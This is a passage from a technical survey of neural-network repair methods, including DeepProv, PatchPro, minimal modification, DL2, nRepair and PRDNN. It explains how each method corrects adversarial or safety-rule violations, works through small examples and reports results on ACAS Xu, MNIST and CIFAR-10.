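*DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) alters the signals inside a network while it runs, without changing the weights. It records which neurons are active, and how strongly, on clean inputs and on inputs altered by an attack. It then trains a second network to tell these records apart and examines which neurons that network relies on. If a suspect neuron is active only under attack, DeepProv sets its output to zero; otherwise, it replaces the output with a typical value from clean inputs. It ranks these changes by the accuracy gained under attack minus the accuracy lost on clean inputs, and discards those with no net benefit.

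The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after repair. In each row, the same attack was used to guide the repair and to test it. Cuckoo is a malware detector, and the attack on it adds features to a malicious program until the detector classifies it as harmless.

| Network | Attack | Under attack, before → after | Clean inputs, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | FGSM | 5.89 → 73.10 | 97.70 → 97.11 |
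| MNIST digits | Square | 38.43 → 58.30 | 97.70 → 97.57 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | PGD | 3.14 → 63.29 | 87.94 → 84.67 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | APGD-DLR | 4.14 → 26.29 | 87.94 → 85.52 |
| Cuckoo malware | Bit-Flip | 52.58 → 87.85 | 95.4 → 94.96 |

These are large improvements for little loss on clean inputs, but they depend heavily on which attack guided the repair. The MNIST repair guided by Square, an attack that needs no access to the network's gradients, reached only 9.03% accuracy under FGSM, a simple one-step gradient attack. The repair guided by FGSM carried over well to PGD but raised accuracy under Square by just two points, to 40.51%. On ResNet18, the changes alone had less effect, so Ben Hmida and colleagues added a detector that applies them only to inputs it flags as attacks. As discussed in the last section, a failed attack does not prove robustness, and an attacker may also choose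 a different method from the one that guided the repair.

### A fault between the samples

All these methods lack a guarantee for the same reason. The search compares candidate networks by their scores on finitely many inputs, and a specification usually covers infinitely many. Suppose the rule is that the output must not exceed 1 for any x from 0 to 1, and the search returns this network of three ReLU units:

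f(x) = 40·ReLU(x − 0.42) − 80·ReLU(x − 0.45) + 40·ReLU(x − 0.48).

The output is 0 at the eleven test points 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. The violation rate on this sample is therefore zero, so the search stops and reports success. But between 0.4 and 0.5, the output rises to 1.2 at x = 0.45 and then returns to 0, breaking the rule everywhere between 0.445 and 0.455.

A finer grid would catch this fault, but moving the three bends closer together and increasing the weights would hide it again. Random sampling is also limited, since 10,000 clean samples can rule out only faults that fill more than about 0.03% of the region, as the previous section showed. With five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, a fault that spans a tenth of each input's range fills only 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, of the region, and 10,000 samples would miss it about 90% of the time. In a collision-avoidance network, such a fault could cover a whole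 class of encounters, with a continuous range of distances, angles and speeds.

A low violation rate on the samples that guided the search is weaker evidence than these figures suggest. The search tried many candidates on those samples and kept the one with the best score, so the low rate may partly reflect a lucky fit to those points. Fresh samples remove this bias, but faults can still lie between the sampled points. Some of these faults may be new, because CARE changes inner weights and so moves the bends in the network's output.

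### Running a verifier afterwards

The main arguments for these methods are their speed and range. CARE removed the backdoor from the traffic-sign classifier, which has 107,595 neurons, in about eight minutes on a dual-core computer with 8 gigabytes of memory. Arachne also worked on a recurrent network that classifies the sentiment of tweets. In their comparison of repair methods, Ma and colleagues credit CARE, Arachne and I-REPAIR with handling smoothly curved activation functions, whereas the available programs for PRDNN, REASSURE and APRNN need functions made of straight pieces. Searching with samples also makes it easy to handle rules that a network can satisfy in several ways, such as properties 2 and 8, because the search only has to check whether each output is acceptable. Ma and colleagues object that most heuristic methods need large amounts of data and cannot handle properties that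 cover a whole region.

A developer can answer the second objection by running a verifier on the repaired network. A proof of correctness does not depend on the method that produced the weights. If a sound verifier proves that a network repaired by CARE satisfies a property, the network is as safe with respect to that property as one repaired by a provable method. With today's verifiers, this is practical for networks as small as those of ACAS Xu.

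If the verifier instead finds a counterexample, the developer has to reject the network. They can add the counterexample to the sample and search again, but nothing ensures that the next network will pass or that the process will ever end. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) proves that such repeated repair terminates for linear models and single ReLU neurons, but can go on forever for ReLU networks when the set of inputs is unbounded. The negative result does not apply directly to the ACAS Xu regions, which are bounded, but it rules out a general guarantee of termination. The theorems also assume that each round corrects every counterexample collected so far, which CARE's search may fail to do.

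The verifier may also return "unknown", in which case the developer knows only that the repaired network passed its tests. This is most likely on large networks, where heuristic repair is most attractive. According to Ma and colleagues, complete, solver-based verifiers can handle networks with hundreds of neurons, and faster, incomplete ones can handle around 100,000. A standard verifier cannot check some of CARE's requirements at all. The fairness requirement compares average outcomes between groups, and the backdoor requirement limits how often an attack succeeds, so neither states which outputs are acceptable for every input in a region. To use a standard verifier, the developer would first have to write a different property, which the repaired network might violate.

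## PatchPro: robustness repair with a proof

CARE and similar methods repair the network first, and any proof comes from running a verifier afterwards. PatchPro uses the verifier during the repair. It trains small extra networks, called patches, to lower the verifier's bound on the worst error in a region. When that bound reaches zero, the region is proved robust. Chi, Ma and colleagues first described the method as AdvRepair in *ADVREPAIR* (2024). The name PatchPro comes from the later version, *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, presented at a software engineering conference in May 2025.

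The developer supplies images x₁, ..., xₙ and an adversarial example for each one, which is an altered copy that the network labels differently even though no pixel has changed by more than r. To make the network robust, PatchPro tries to ensure that it gives the right label throughout the box of radius r around each image, whereas point repair would correct only the altered copies.

### How a patch joins the network

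The original network N keeps all its weights. PatchPro adds one patch Pᵢ for each listed image, along with an indicator, a fixed test of whether every pixel of an input x lies within r of its value in xᵢ. If x passes the test for box i alone, the repaired network computes

F(x) = N(x) + Pᵢ(x).

PatchPro's patch adds a correction to each label's score. Chi and colleagues took the idea of patching from REASSURE, the method of *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*. REASSURE's patch covers only the single linear region that contains the faulty input, while a PatchPro box can span many linear regions. PREPARED, from *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, also gives a proof over a whole region, but it changes the network's own weights instead of adding a patch.

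Leaving N unchanged protects its accuracy but makes the repaired network much bigger. The smaller of the two patch designs that Chi and colleagues tried has three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 16 units. For MNIST, where images have 784 pixels and there are ten labels, each patch has about 55,600 weights, or about 56 million in total for 1,000 images.

The repaired network adds up the patches of every box that contains the input, but training considers each patch separately. Overlapping boxes would therefore be a problem, because a proof for one patch does not cover the sum of two. Two boxes overlap only if the listed images differ by at most 2r in every pixel, which is unlikely for different handwritten digits but could easily happen in a five-input controller.

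### How verification enters the training

For each wrong label ℓ, let d_ℓ(x) be the score of ℓ minus the score of the correct label. The box is safe from attack if every d_ℓ stays below zero throughout it. PatchPro runs DeepPoly, a bound-propagation verifier, on the network and patch together. DeepPoly combines the linear bounds on the individual units into a bound that contains only the input pixels:

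d_ℓ(x) ≤ α_ℓ·x + β_ℓ for all x in the box.

The largest value of the right-hand side is easy to compute. Each pixel takes the top of its range if its coefficient in α_ℓ is positive and the bottom if it is negative. Call this value B_ℓ. The training loss is

L = sum over all wrong labels ℓ of max(B_ℓ, 0).

Gradient descent then adjusts the patch's weights to reduce L. If L reaches zero, the patched network scores no wrong label above the correct one for any input in the box. Adversarial training does not guarantee this, because its loss is computed at a single attacked point.

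The two-unit network from the first section can serve as a one-input example. Suppose the wrong label's score exceeds the correct label's by

d(x) = 0.7 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1),

and the developer lists x = 1 with r = 0.5. The label is right at x = 1, where d = −0.3, but an attack finds x = 0.6, where d = 0.1. On the box from 0.5 to 1.5, the upper line for ReLU(x − 1) is 0.5x − 0.25, so

d(x) ≤ 0.7 − x + 0.5x − 0.25 = 0.45 − 0.5x.

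This bound is largest at x = 0.5, where it equals 0.2. If the patch subtracts a constant c from d, the loss becomes max(0.2 − c, 0), and the proof covers the whole box once c exceeds 0.2. A correction of 0.15 would have fixed the input the attack found but left x = 0.5 wrong. At x = 0.4, just outside the box, d is 0.3 and the proof does not apply.

On real images, the bounds are often too loose for the loss to reach zero on the first attempt. PatchPro then takes the pieces of the box with the largest losses, cuts each in half to tighten the bounds, and resumes training. It cuts along the pixel with the largest product of the loss's slope and the range's width.

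The program stops after a maximum number of rounds and returns the repaired network even if some losses have not reached zero. The guarantee therefore covers only the runs in which every loss reaches zero. A developer who wants provable repair in the strict sense has to reject any run that ends without a complete proof.

### Inputs outside the listed boxes

Most inputs fall in none of the boxes. For these, PatchPro chooses patches by a heuristic and proves nothing about the result. For such an input x′, it considers only patches whose listed image xᵢ has the label that N gives x′. It ranks them by the cosine similarity between the scores N(x′) and N(xᵢ), which measures how closely the two lists of scores point in the same direction. It then adds the top ten patches to N(x′).

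Chi and colleagues also keep the same ten patches for every image within r of x′, so the patches are chosen before the attack. In practice, a classifier often receives only the altered image. If the alteration has changed N's label, the rule selects patches for the wrong label. Chi and colleagues suggest running a separate detector to identify adversarial examples and recover the right label with high probability, but the defence then depends on the detector. The listed boxes avoid this problem because the indicator compares the incoming image directly with xᵢ.

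One variant uses fewer resources by training one patch per label instead of one per image. It needs no ranking, but it can generalise much worse. On the smaller of two fully connected MNIST networks, with 50 listed images and a radius of 0.3, 86.4% of test images withstood attack with one patch per image, compared with 44.6% with one per label.

### Results on digits and photographs

Chi and colleagues tested PatchPro on three MNIST networks (two fully connected, one convolutional) with radii of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3, and on two much larger CIFAR-10 classifiers, VGG19 and ResNet18, with radii of 4/255 and 8/255. For each repair, they used projected gradient descent to generate between 50 and 1,000 adversarial examples. They then attacked the repaired networks with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks.

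The table gives the results for the convolutional MNIST network with 200 listed images and a radius of 0.1. TRADES is a form of adversarial training, and ART trains the original weights against a verifier's bounds. The second-to-last column covers the 10,000 test images.

| Method | Adversarial examples corrected | Accuracy lost (points) | Listed boxes that withstood AutoAttack | Test images that withstood AutoAttack | Time (seconds) |
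|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | 0% | 2.8 | 0.5% | 8.2% | 8 |
| PRDNN | 100% | 2.2 | 0% | 0% | 41 |
| APRNN | 100% | 0.3 | 0.5% | 9.2% | 179 |
| REASSURE | 100% | 0.0 | 0% | 0% | 1,801 |
| TRADES | 91.5% | 0.4 | 62% | 53.3% | 18 |
| ART | 20% | 88.5 | 11% | 9.8% | 1,108 |
| PatchPro | 100% | 0.0 | 100% | about 98% | 75 |

PRDNN, APRNN and REASSURE corrected every listed adversarial example, but their guarantees covered only those points, and AutoAttack found another adversarial example in almost every box. ART aimed at whole regions, but on a network with 784 inputs it reduced accuracy to near chance.

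PatchPro's advantage in accuracy was larger on the smaller fully connected network, where PRDNN lost between 26 and 77 percentage points and PatchPro lost none. PatchPro's running time grew with the number of images, from about 13 seconds for 50 to as much as 21 minutes for 1,000.

On the smaller fully connected network, at a radius of 0.3, PatchPro corrected 94% of the adversarial examples from 50 listed images, leaving three wrong, and 99.6% of those from 1,000 images, leaving four. A box that still contains a misclassified input cannot have been proved, so neither run ended with a complete proof. In the run with 50 images, AutoAttack succeeded in four of the boxes. Chi and colleagues nevertheless write that PatchPro corrected 100% on MNIST and credit this to its provable construction.

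PatchPro provides no proof for VGG19 and ResNet18, because DeepPoly needs too much memory on such networks and its bounds become too loose after many layers. It instead works on the features, the numbers that the convolutional layers pass to the final, fully connected ones. It samples images from each box, computes their features, and trains the patch on the smallest box that contains those features. An unsampled image may have features outside that box, so even a zero loss would prove nothing about the original region.

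PatchPro corrected every listed example without losing accuracy, and AutoAttack failed in every listed box. With VGG19, 93.4% of test images withstood attack in all but one setting. With ResNet18, 88.3% did. These figures are about the same as the networks' ordinary accuracy. TRADES stayed below 7%, but it had at most 1,000 adversarial examples to train on. Repairs with 1,000 listed images took about an hour and a half.

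These figures are surprisingly high, since adversarial training on the full CIFAR-10 training set reached only about 36% under attack in the *CTBENCH* comparison, though on a different network. A likely reason is that the test selects the patches before the attack, using the label N gave the clean image. All ten patches come from images with that label, and training has made each patch favour it. Adding them pushes the score towards that label, whatever the attacker then does to the pixels. This may also explain the absence of drawdown, because the patches reinforce whatever label N gave, even a wrong one. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a classifier would perform if it received the altered image first.

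### Local proofs and safety rules

When every loss reaches zero, the guarantee covers all images in the listed boxes, including ones that no attack has tried. But each of these images is a near copy of a listed one. Shifting a handwritten digit sideways by one pixel turns some pixels along its edges from nearly black to nearly white. This change is far larger than 0.3, so the shifted digit lies outside the original digit's box.

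Local proofs establish a rule over a large region only if their boxes cover it. ACAS Xu has five inputs, so covering the region with boxes a tenth as wide as each input's range would take 100,000 boxes. That is conceivable, but someone would first need to know the right advisory for each box, which is what a written rule is meant to provide.

Robustness can be the wrong requirement for a controller. A collision-avoidance network has to change its advice at some distance as an intruder approaches, but a robustness box that spans this distance requires the same advice on both sides.

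Patches can enforce a written rule. With minor changes to the algorithm, Chi and colleagues used 500 sampled counterexamples to repair 35 ACAS Xu networks that violated property 2. The repaired networks handled all of these correctly, along with 5,000 other counterexamples, and agreed with the originals on the test inputs. Chi and colleagues class these repairs as provable. The value of a proof for safety therefore depends mostly on the property the developer chose.

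In some systems, robustness is the property that matters. Chi and colleagues call local robustness a safety property because it rules out unwanted behaviour on a stated set of inputs. Ma and colleagues describe an attacker who imperceptibly alters the image of a particular traffic sign, such as a stop sign, so that the network reads it as a yield sign. Here the misclassification is itself the hazard, and the dangerous inputs are known in advance. A proof that every image within r of the stop sign receives the label "stop" rules out this attack, even if the attacker knows every weight in the network and its patches.

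The argument holds only if the listed images are the dangerous ones and the attacker stays within the box. Chi and colleagues listed images on which their attack had succeeded, which is a sensible way to test a repair method but doesn't show which mistakes cause harm. A car maker would have to list images of the signs that matter, as its cameras record them. The proof would then cover slight tampering with the recorded image, but not a sticker on the sign, because a sticker changes a few pixels by much more than r.

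## First attempts to repair against written safety rules

PatchPro's boxes suit hazards that a developer can list image by image. A written rule, however, covers a large region of inputs, and nobody knows beforehand where in it the faults lie. Property 8, for example, requires a collision-avoidance network to either continue or end a weak left turn. Three methods from 2019 and 2020 could address such rules before SpecRepair did. Minimal modification, which looks for the smallest weight change, never finished its one ACAS Xu repair. DL2 adds the rule to the training objective but does not prove that the network follows it. nRepair produced proofs for most of the ACAS Xu networks it tried, but it made the networks up to about twenty times larger.

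### Asking a verifier for weights

A verifier normally takes a fixed network and searches for an input. In *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020) instead fixed the inputs and used the verifier to search for weights. The developer lists some inputs with their correct labels, and the method looks for the network closest to the original that labels them all correctly. It measures closeness by either the largest change to any single weight (the L∞ norm) or the total size of all the changes (the L1 norm).

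Their example network has two inputs a and b, two hidden ReLU units and two labels:

h₁ = ReLU(a − 2b), h₂ = ReLU(2a − b),

score 1 = h₁ − h₂, score 2 = h₂ − h₁.

For a = 3 and b = 4, the hidden units have the values 0 and 2, so the scores are −2 and 2 and the network picks label 2. Suppose label 1 is correct. If every weight may change, the scores contain products of unknown weights, and the search becomes very hard even for a small network. Goldberger and colleagues therefore change one layer at a time. Let w₁ to w₄ be the changes to the hidden layer's weights. The input stays fixed at (3, 4), so

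h₁ = ReLU(3w₁ + 4w₃ − 5), h₂ = ReLU(3w₂ + 4w₄ + 2).

This is an ordinary ReLU network whose inputs are the four weight changes. A verifier can determine whether any changes between −δ and δ make score 1 at least as high as score 2. Any changes it finds are the repair, and a proof that none exist rules out a repair that small in this layer. Repeating the query with larger or smaller δ narrows down the smallest δ that works. Here it is 2/7, which lowers h₂ to zero and ties the scores. For label 1 to score strictly higher, h₁ must rise above zero, which requires a δ just over 5/7.

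The query must contain one copy of the network for each listed input, and all the copies share the same weight changes. The query therefore grows with the number of inputs.

This construction shows that repairing one layer for a list of inputs is no harder than verification. It is also no easier, because any verification problem can be converted into a repair problem. A verification problem asks whether some point in a box leads a network to a certain output. The conversion adds a new layer in front of the network, with a single input that always equals 1. The new layer's weights then supply the values that the old inputs did (after a shift that makes them all positive), so finding suitable weights for that layer means finding the point. Because verification is NP-complete, repairing even a single layer is NP-hard, as Sotoudeh and Thakur point out. Every known general method can take exponential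 time in the worst case.

The output layer is easy to repair because, as the first section explained, no ReLU follows it. In the example, the hidden values stay at 0 and 2. If the two output weights on h₂ change by u and v, the scores become −2 + 2u and 2 + 2v, which are linear in u and v. A linear program finds the smallest change, u = 1 and v = −1, which again ties the scores. However, the largest weight change is 3.5 times what the hidden layer needed for a tie. PRDNN later avoided the hardness of repairing hidden layers by altering the architecture so that repairing any single layer becomes a linear program.

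Goldberger and colleagues used linear programming only for the L∞ norm. For the L1 norm they used a slower verifier, because absolute values are not linear. The verifier was unnecessary for the output layer because, as Sotoudeh and Thakur note, extra variables can make the problem linear. One can replace |u| with a new variable t, require t ≥ u and t ≥ −u, and minimise t.

### What the smallest change costs

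Goldberger and colleagues' measurements only partly support the argument for minimal changes, which is that they should disturb other behaviour least. They studied watermarks, which are images that a network's maker trains it to label oddly so that the maker can later recognise a copy. Removing a watermark means forcing a different label on a listed input, so the calculation is the same as for point repair. Their digit classifier had 150 hidden units and 97% accuracy, and they changed only its output layer.

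| Watermarks removed | Average accuracy, L∞ norm | Average accuracy, L1 norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 94% |
| 5 | 59% | 86% |
| 100 | 5% | not attempted |

Removing all 100 watermarks left the classifier worse than random guessing. The L∞ norm measures only the largest change to any weight, so the other weights can change by up to that amount without increasing the total. In the case Goldberger and colleagues plotted, almost all of the 1,500 output weights changed. Under the L1 norm, the whole change went into a single weight. That usually did less damage, but for one watermark it reduced accuracy to 56%. The size of the weight change is therefore a poor guide to drawdown, at least when the repair can change only the last layer.

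### Three modifications in several days

Correcting a list of inputs does not enforce property 8 over its whole region, so Goldberger and colleagues put the weight search inside a loop. A verifier checks the network. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the loop adds it to the list, computes the smallest change to the original network that corrects everything on the list, and verifies again. The loop is not guaranteed to end, but if it does, the repaired network satisfies the property on the whole region. No smaller change to the same layer could have done so, because any network that satisfies the property must also be right on the listed inputs.

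Goldberger and colleagues did not finish repairing the ACAS Xu network that violates property 8. They stopped the procedure after several days, while it was verifying the network after the third modification. The first two modifications each changed one output weight and the third changed two, all by a few thousandths. They suggest that the fault may have been hard to remove because the counterexamples were far apart.

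Sotoudeh and Thakur summarise this run as the repair of three points in a few days. The count is fair, but their comparison with their own thirty-second repair is less fair, because the run stopped in the verification step and they did not have to verify the full five-dimensional region. Today's much faster verifiers would let the loop run further, but nobody knows how many more counterexamples it would need, or whether changing the output layer alone can satisfy the property. Refaeli and Katz (2021), in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, extended the approach to changes in several layers with a tool called 3M-DNN.

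### Searching over weights and inputs together

A solver could in principle skip the loop and work on the whole requirement at once:

there are weights w such that, for every x in X, N_w(x) is in Y.

*Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) takes this direct approach using Z3, an SMT solver, which is a general-purpose solver for logical formulas that contain arithmetic. The formula can express any of the ACAS Xu rules, including those that a network may satisfy in several ways, and any solution is proven to satisfy the rules it encodes.

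Repair is harder than verification because the new weights must satisfy the rule for every input. A single run of the network can confirm a counterexample, but confirming proposed weights requires solving a whole verification problem. The paper places the task in the complexity class Σ₂, which most computer scientists believe to be harder than NP. The formula also multiplies unknown weights by unknown inputs, and Z3's method for such formulas can take time doubly exponential in the number of variables.

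The networks this search repaired were therefore tiny, with two inputs each and 22 parameters in one case and 162 in the other, whereas an ACAS Xu network has about 13,000. Even on these networks, Z3 could change only one or two weights at a time, with a limit of 600 seconds per attempt. All the properties were robustness properties, so the method's ability to handle written safety rules remained theoretical.

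The smaller network started at 99.5% accuracy. When only one weight was changed to repair one property, the best result was 86.9%. Changing two weights raised the best result to 99.3%, but trying all 231 pairs under several settings took about 26 hours of solver time, compared with seven minutes for the single weights. The 162-parameter network has 13,041 pairs, and the search for a repair of both its properties together covered only 45 of them, built from the single weights that had worked best. The best of these repairs kept 99.6% accuracy.

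A simple and much faster alternative was to retrain the network on points from the violated region, run a verifier, and repeat this up to 20 times. This finished within tens of seconds and kept between 94.6% and 97.8% accuracy, always slightly below the direct search. However, the search reported the best of many attempts, while retraining had one attempt per property and little tuning. The small difference in accuracy is therefore weak evidence for the direct search, which could not scale to networks of practical size.

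### DL2: a rule as a training penalty

Gradient descent can handle far larger networks, but it needs a quantity to reduce, and a rule is either true or false. DL2, from Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, translates the rule into a loss that is zero when the rule holds and positive when it fails. Three translations do most of the work:

- "s ≤ t" becomes max(s − t, 0);
- "P and Q" becomes loss(P) + loss(Q);
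- "P or Q" becomes loss(P) × loss(Q).

The sum of two losses is zero only if both are zero, which matches a logical "and", and their product is zero if either is zero, which matches a logical "or".

Property 8 needs all three. Write c for the score of "clear of conflict", and wl, wr, sl and sr for the weak and strong turns. The lowest score determines the advice, so the rule is "c is the lowest score, or wl is". The first half becomes

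A = max(c − wl, 0) + max(c − wr, 0) + max(c − sl, 0) + max(c − sr, 0),

and the second becomes

B = max(wl − c, 0) + max(wl − wr, 0) + max(wl − sl, 0) + max(wl − sr, 0).

The loss is A × B. Suppose the network gives c = 0.4, wl = 0.3, wr = 0.6, sl = 0.1 and sr = 0.7, so that it wrongly advises a strong left turn. Then A = 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, B = 0.2, and the loss is 0.08. The loss is most sensitive to sl, falling at a rate of 0.6 as sl rises. Gradient descent therefore mainly raises the score of the forbidden advisory. Once sl reaches 0.3, B and the loss are both zero.

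To enforce a rule beyond the training examples, DL2 alternates between two steps. For each training sample, it uses projected gradient descent to search the permitted region for a nearby input that breaks the rule. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the rule's loss at that input, along with the usual loss for wrong labels. Fischer and colleagues present DL2 as a training method, but a developer can also use it for repair by resuming the training of an existing network.

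The DL2 experiments mostly imposed rules on image classifiers and did not include ACAS Xu. Some of the results appear below as percentages, first for ordinary training and then for DL2. FASHION is a dataset of clothing pictures.

| Data | Rule | Rule satisfied | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | high confidence in the right label throughout a small box | 0 → 99.96 | 99.56 → 99.60 |
| FASHION | limited change in the scores when the image changes | 0 → 98.64 | 92.79 → 81.10 |
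| CIFAR-10 | near an image of a car, "truck" scores above "dog" | 50.47 → 99.42 | 91.89 → 88.99 |
| MNIST | between two images, the output is a matching blend | 17.58 → 42.19 | 98.27 → 97.60 |

DL2 made most rules hold far more often, but sometimes reduced accuracy substantially. Rules that involve such a search made each pass through the training data about ten times slower, which is still practical for networks far larger than Z3 can handle.

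None of these percentages is a guarantee, and even 100 percent would not be. Fischer and colleagues prove that, for any single input, the loss is zero exactly when the rule holds. But training computes the loss only at inputs found by the search, which uses gradient descent and can miss a violation. PatchPro's loss instead comes from bounds that hold over a whole box of inputs.

A small average loss is even weaker evidence that a network obeys a rule. For example, a rule might require the two-unit network y = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) to satisfy y ≤ −0.6 for x from 0.5 to 1.5. The loss, max(y + 0.6, 0), is zero at x = 1, 1.2 and 1.4, and its average over the interval is only 0.005. Yet the network breaks the rule between x = 0.5 and 0.6, a tenth of the interval. Multiplying losses to represent "or" makes small values even harder to interpret, because a network that misses each of two alternatives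 by 0.01 has a loss of only 0.0001.

### nRepair: corrected copies for parts of the region

nRepair, from Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly*, keeps the verifier in charge throughout. Later papers disagree about what it changes. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues describe it as sending violating inputs to a modified copy of the network, whereas Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving*, describe it as modifying the most relevant neurons. Its algorithm does both.

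It starts by running DeepPoly, the bound-propagation verifier that PatchPro also uses, on the rule's input region. If the proof fails, nRepair cuts the region in half and treats each half separately, and so on until DeepPoly proves a piece safe or nRepair can't divide it further. For each piece that still fails, a solver finds a counterexample. nRepair then takes a copy of the network and measures how strongly each neuron's output affects the violation there. For property 2, the violation is the share of "clear of conflict" in the exponentials of the five scores, which should be smaller. In the copy, the most influential neuron gets a constant output:

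new output = output at the counterexample − η × gradient of the violation,

where η is a step size. DeepPoly checks the copy on the entire piece, and if the proof fails again, nRepair adjusts another neuron or the same one again. In an ACAS Xu network it may alter up to 15 of the 300 neurons. Dong and colleagues speak of tuning weights in their introduction, but the algorithm leaves the weights alone and fixes neuron outputs because this is faster.

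In the finished network, gates test which piece an input belongs to. An input from a repaired piece goes to that piece's copy, and every other input goes to the original network.

The two-unit network can illustrate the procedure, again with the rule y ≤ −0.6 for x from 0.5 to 1.5. One cut splits this range in half at x = 1. From 1 to 1.5 the output is −1, so DeepPoly proves that half safe. From 0.5 to 1 the output is −x, and x = 0.5 is a counterexample. The first hidden unit is 0.5 there, and raising it lowers y by the same amount. With η = 0.3, the copy holds the unit at 0.8, so the output is −0.8 throughout the lower half and satisfies the rule. The repair also makes the output jump from about −0.5 just below x = 0.5 to −0.8 at that point. In a controller, such a jump could change the advice abruptly as an aircraft crosses the edge of a piece.

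Dong and colleagues tried 36 ACAS Xu repairs: 34 on networks that violated property 2, one on a network that violated property 7 and one on a network that violated property 8. Their reported success rate of 98.46% is the average share of pieces repaired in each network. Their detailed results show that nRepair repaired every piece in 32 of the 36 cases. The other four networks, including the one for property 7, kept at least one faulty piece, so they still violate their properties. Dong and colleagues suggest raising an alarm when an input comes from such a piece, which is a sensible fallback, but someone must then decide what the aircraft should do.

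For property 8, nRepair corrected all 11 failing pieces, taking about three minutes on average. Minimal modification had run for days on the same property. The two methods used different verifiers. nRepair also had an easier task because each piece could have its own correction, while minimal modification needed one set of weights for the entire region. Verification took 99.98% of nRepair's time on ACAS Xu.

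The repairs mostly preserved behaviour that was already acceptable. For each case, Dong and colleagues drew 10,000 random inputs from the rule's region, keeping only those the original network had handled acceptably. The repaired network gave the same advice on 97.51% of them on average, and on 91.67% in the worst case. The advice cannot change outside the region, because the gates send those inputs to the original network.

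The gates matter for this result because a correction that is safe inside its own piece can greatly reduce accuracy elsewhere. In a further 551 tests, Dong and colleagues repaired the robustness of small image classifiers around single images, then used the corrected copy to classify the full test set. The corrected copy kept only 65.5% of the original accuracy on their largest MNIST network and 60.4% on their largest CIFAR-10 network.

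Dong and colleagues report that storing one copy for every piece makes the repaired ACAS Xu networks between 2 and 20 times larger. Each input still passes through only one copy, so the advice takes little longer to compute. Even with a twentyfold increase, all 45 networks would take up about 60 megabytes, far less than the lookup table they were meant to replace. Cutting a region into pieces is a bigger obstacle for networks with many inputs, because halving each of n input ranges just once gives 2ⁿ pieces.

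Bauer-Marquart and colleagues described both nRepair and minimal modification as limited in scale. That criticism applies much more to minimal modification, since nRepair fully repaired 32 networks of the same size as those in SpecRepair's own safety tests. They also object that nRepair handles only fully connected networks, and they report that SpecRepair was more efficient in a direct comparison. Dong and colleagues expect nRepair to extend to any kind of network that has a verifier, but they tested it only on fully connected ones.

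## PRDNN: turning repair into a linear program

nRepair gives each faulty piece of a region its own correction. PRDNN, which Sotoudeh and Thakur presented in 2021 at PLDI, a conference on programming languages, instead makes one change to one layer and applies it to every input. A linear program either finds the smallest such change or proves that none exists. This was already possible for the output layer. PRDNN extends it to any layer, but the repaired network may no longer be an ordinary one.

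### Two effects of one weight

As the first section showed, changing a weight inside a ReLU network can alter both the slope of the output and the place where it bends. In the two-unit network y = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), suppose the weight on x in the second unit changes from 1 to w. At x = 0.75 the output becomes

y = −0.75 + ReLU(0.75w − 1).

As w grows from 1, the output stays the same until w reaches 4/3, because the unit is off. Beyond that, the output rises by 0.75 for every unit of w. A solver looking for a suitable w therefore has to treat "off" and "on" as separate cases. If a repair could switch k units, the solver may have to consider 2ᵏ combinations. Sotoudeh and Thakur call this double role of the weights coupling, and identify it as the reason repairing hidden layers is so hard.

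### Decoupled networks

PRDNN uses two copies of the network, which together form a decoupled network. The activation copy keeps the original weights and determines which units are on for a given input, which is the input's activation pattern. The value copy takes the same input and computes the output. Each of its units passes on its sum if the matching unit in the activation copy is on, and zero otherwise. A unit in the value copy can therefore pass on a negative sum, which an ordinary ReLU never does.

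Before the repair, both copies have the same weights, so the decoupled network computes the same function as the original. The repair changes only the value copy, so each input keeps the same pattern whatever the new weights are. With the pattern fixed, the value copy only multiplies and adds.

If the repair changes a single layer, the output is linear in those changes, because the layers before it supply fixed numbers and the layers after it multiply the result by fixed weights. Changing two layers at once would make the output nonlinear in the changes. For example, if the first unit's inner weight changes by a and its output weight by p, its contribution to the output at x = 0.5 is −0.5(1 + a)(1 − p), which contains the product of a and p. To repair several layers, Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest changing them one after another or solving a harder problem with quadratic constraints.

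The same idea works for networks with smooth activation functions. Each unit in the value copy then uses the tangent to the activation function at its counterpart's input. For tanh and an input of −1, for example, the unit turns a sum z into about −0.76 + 0.42(z + 1). PRDNN can thus repair lists of points in these networks, but its method for regions needs activation functions made of straight pieces.

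### Finding the smallest change

Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate the method by requiring an output between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5, and between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5. The original outputs are −0.5 and −1, so both are wrong. (Their network has a third hidden unit, but it is off at both points.) Let a be the change to the weight in the first unit, b the change to the weight in the second, and c the change to the second unit's constant. In the value copy, the units' sums become

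(1 + a)x and (1 + b)x − 1 + c.

Only the first unit is on at x = 0.5, and both are on at x = 1.5, so the outputs are

−0.5 − 0.5a at x = 0.5, and −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c at x = 1.5.

The requirement at x = 0.5 is −1 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5a ≤ −0.8. Adding 0.5 throughout and dividing by −0.5, which reverses the inequalities, gives 0.6 ≤ a ≤ 1. The requirement at x = 1.5 becomes

0.8 + 1.5a ≤ 1.5b + c ≤ 1 + 1.5a.

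To make |a| + |b| + |c| as small as possible, a should be 0.6, because a larger a would also require a larger b or c. The sum 1.5b + c must then be at least 1.7. A unit of b adds 1.5 to this sum and a unit of c adds only 1, so the change is smallest when c is zero and b is 1.7/1.5, or about 1.133. The total change is about 1.733, and the new outputs are −0.8 and −0.2.

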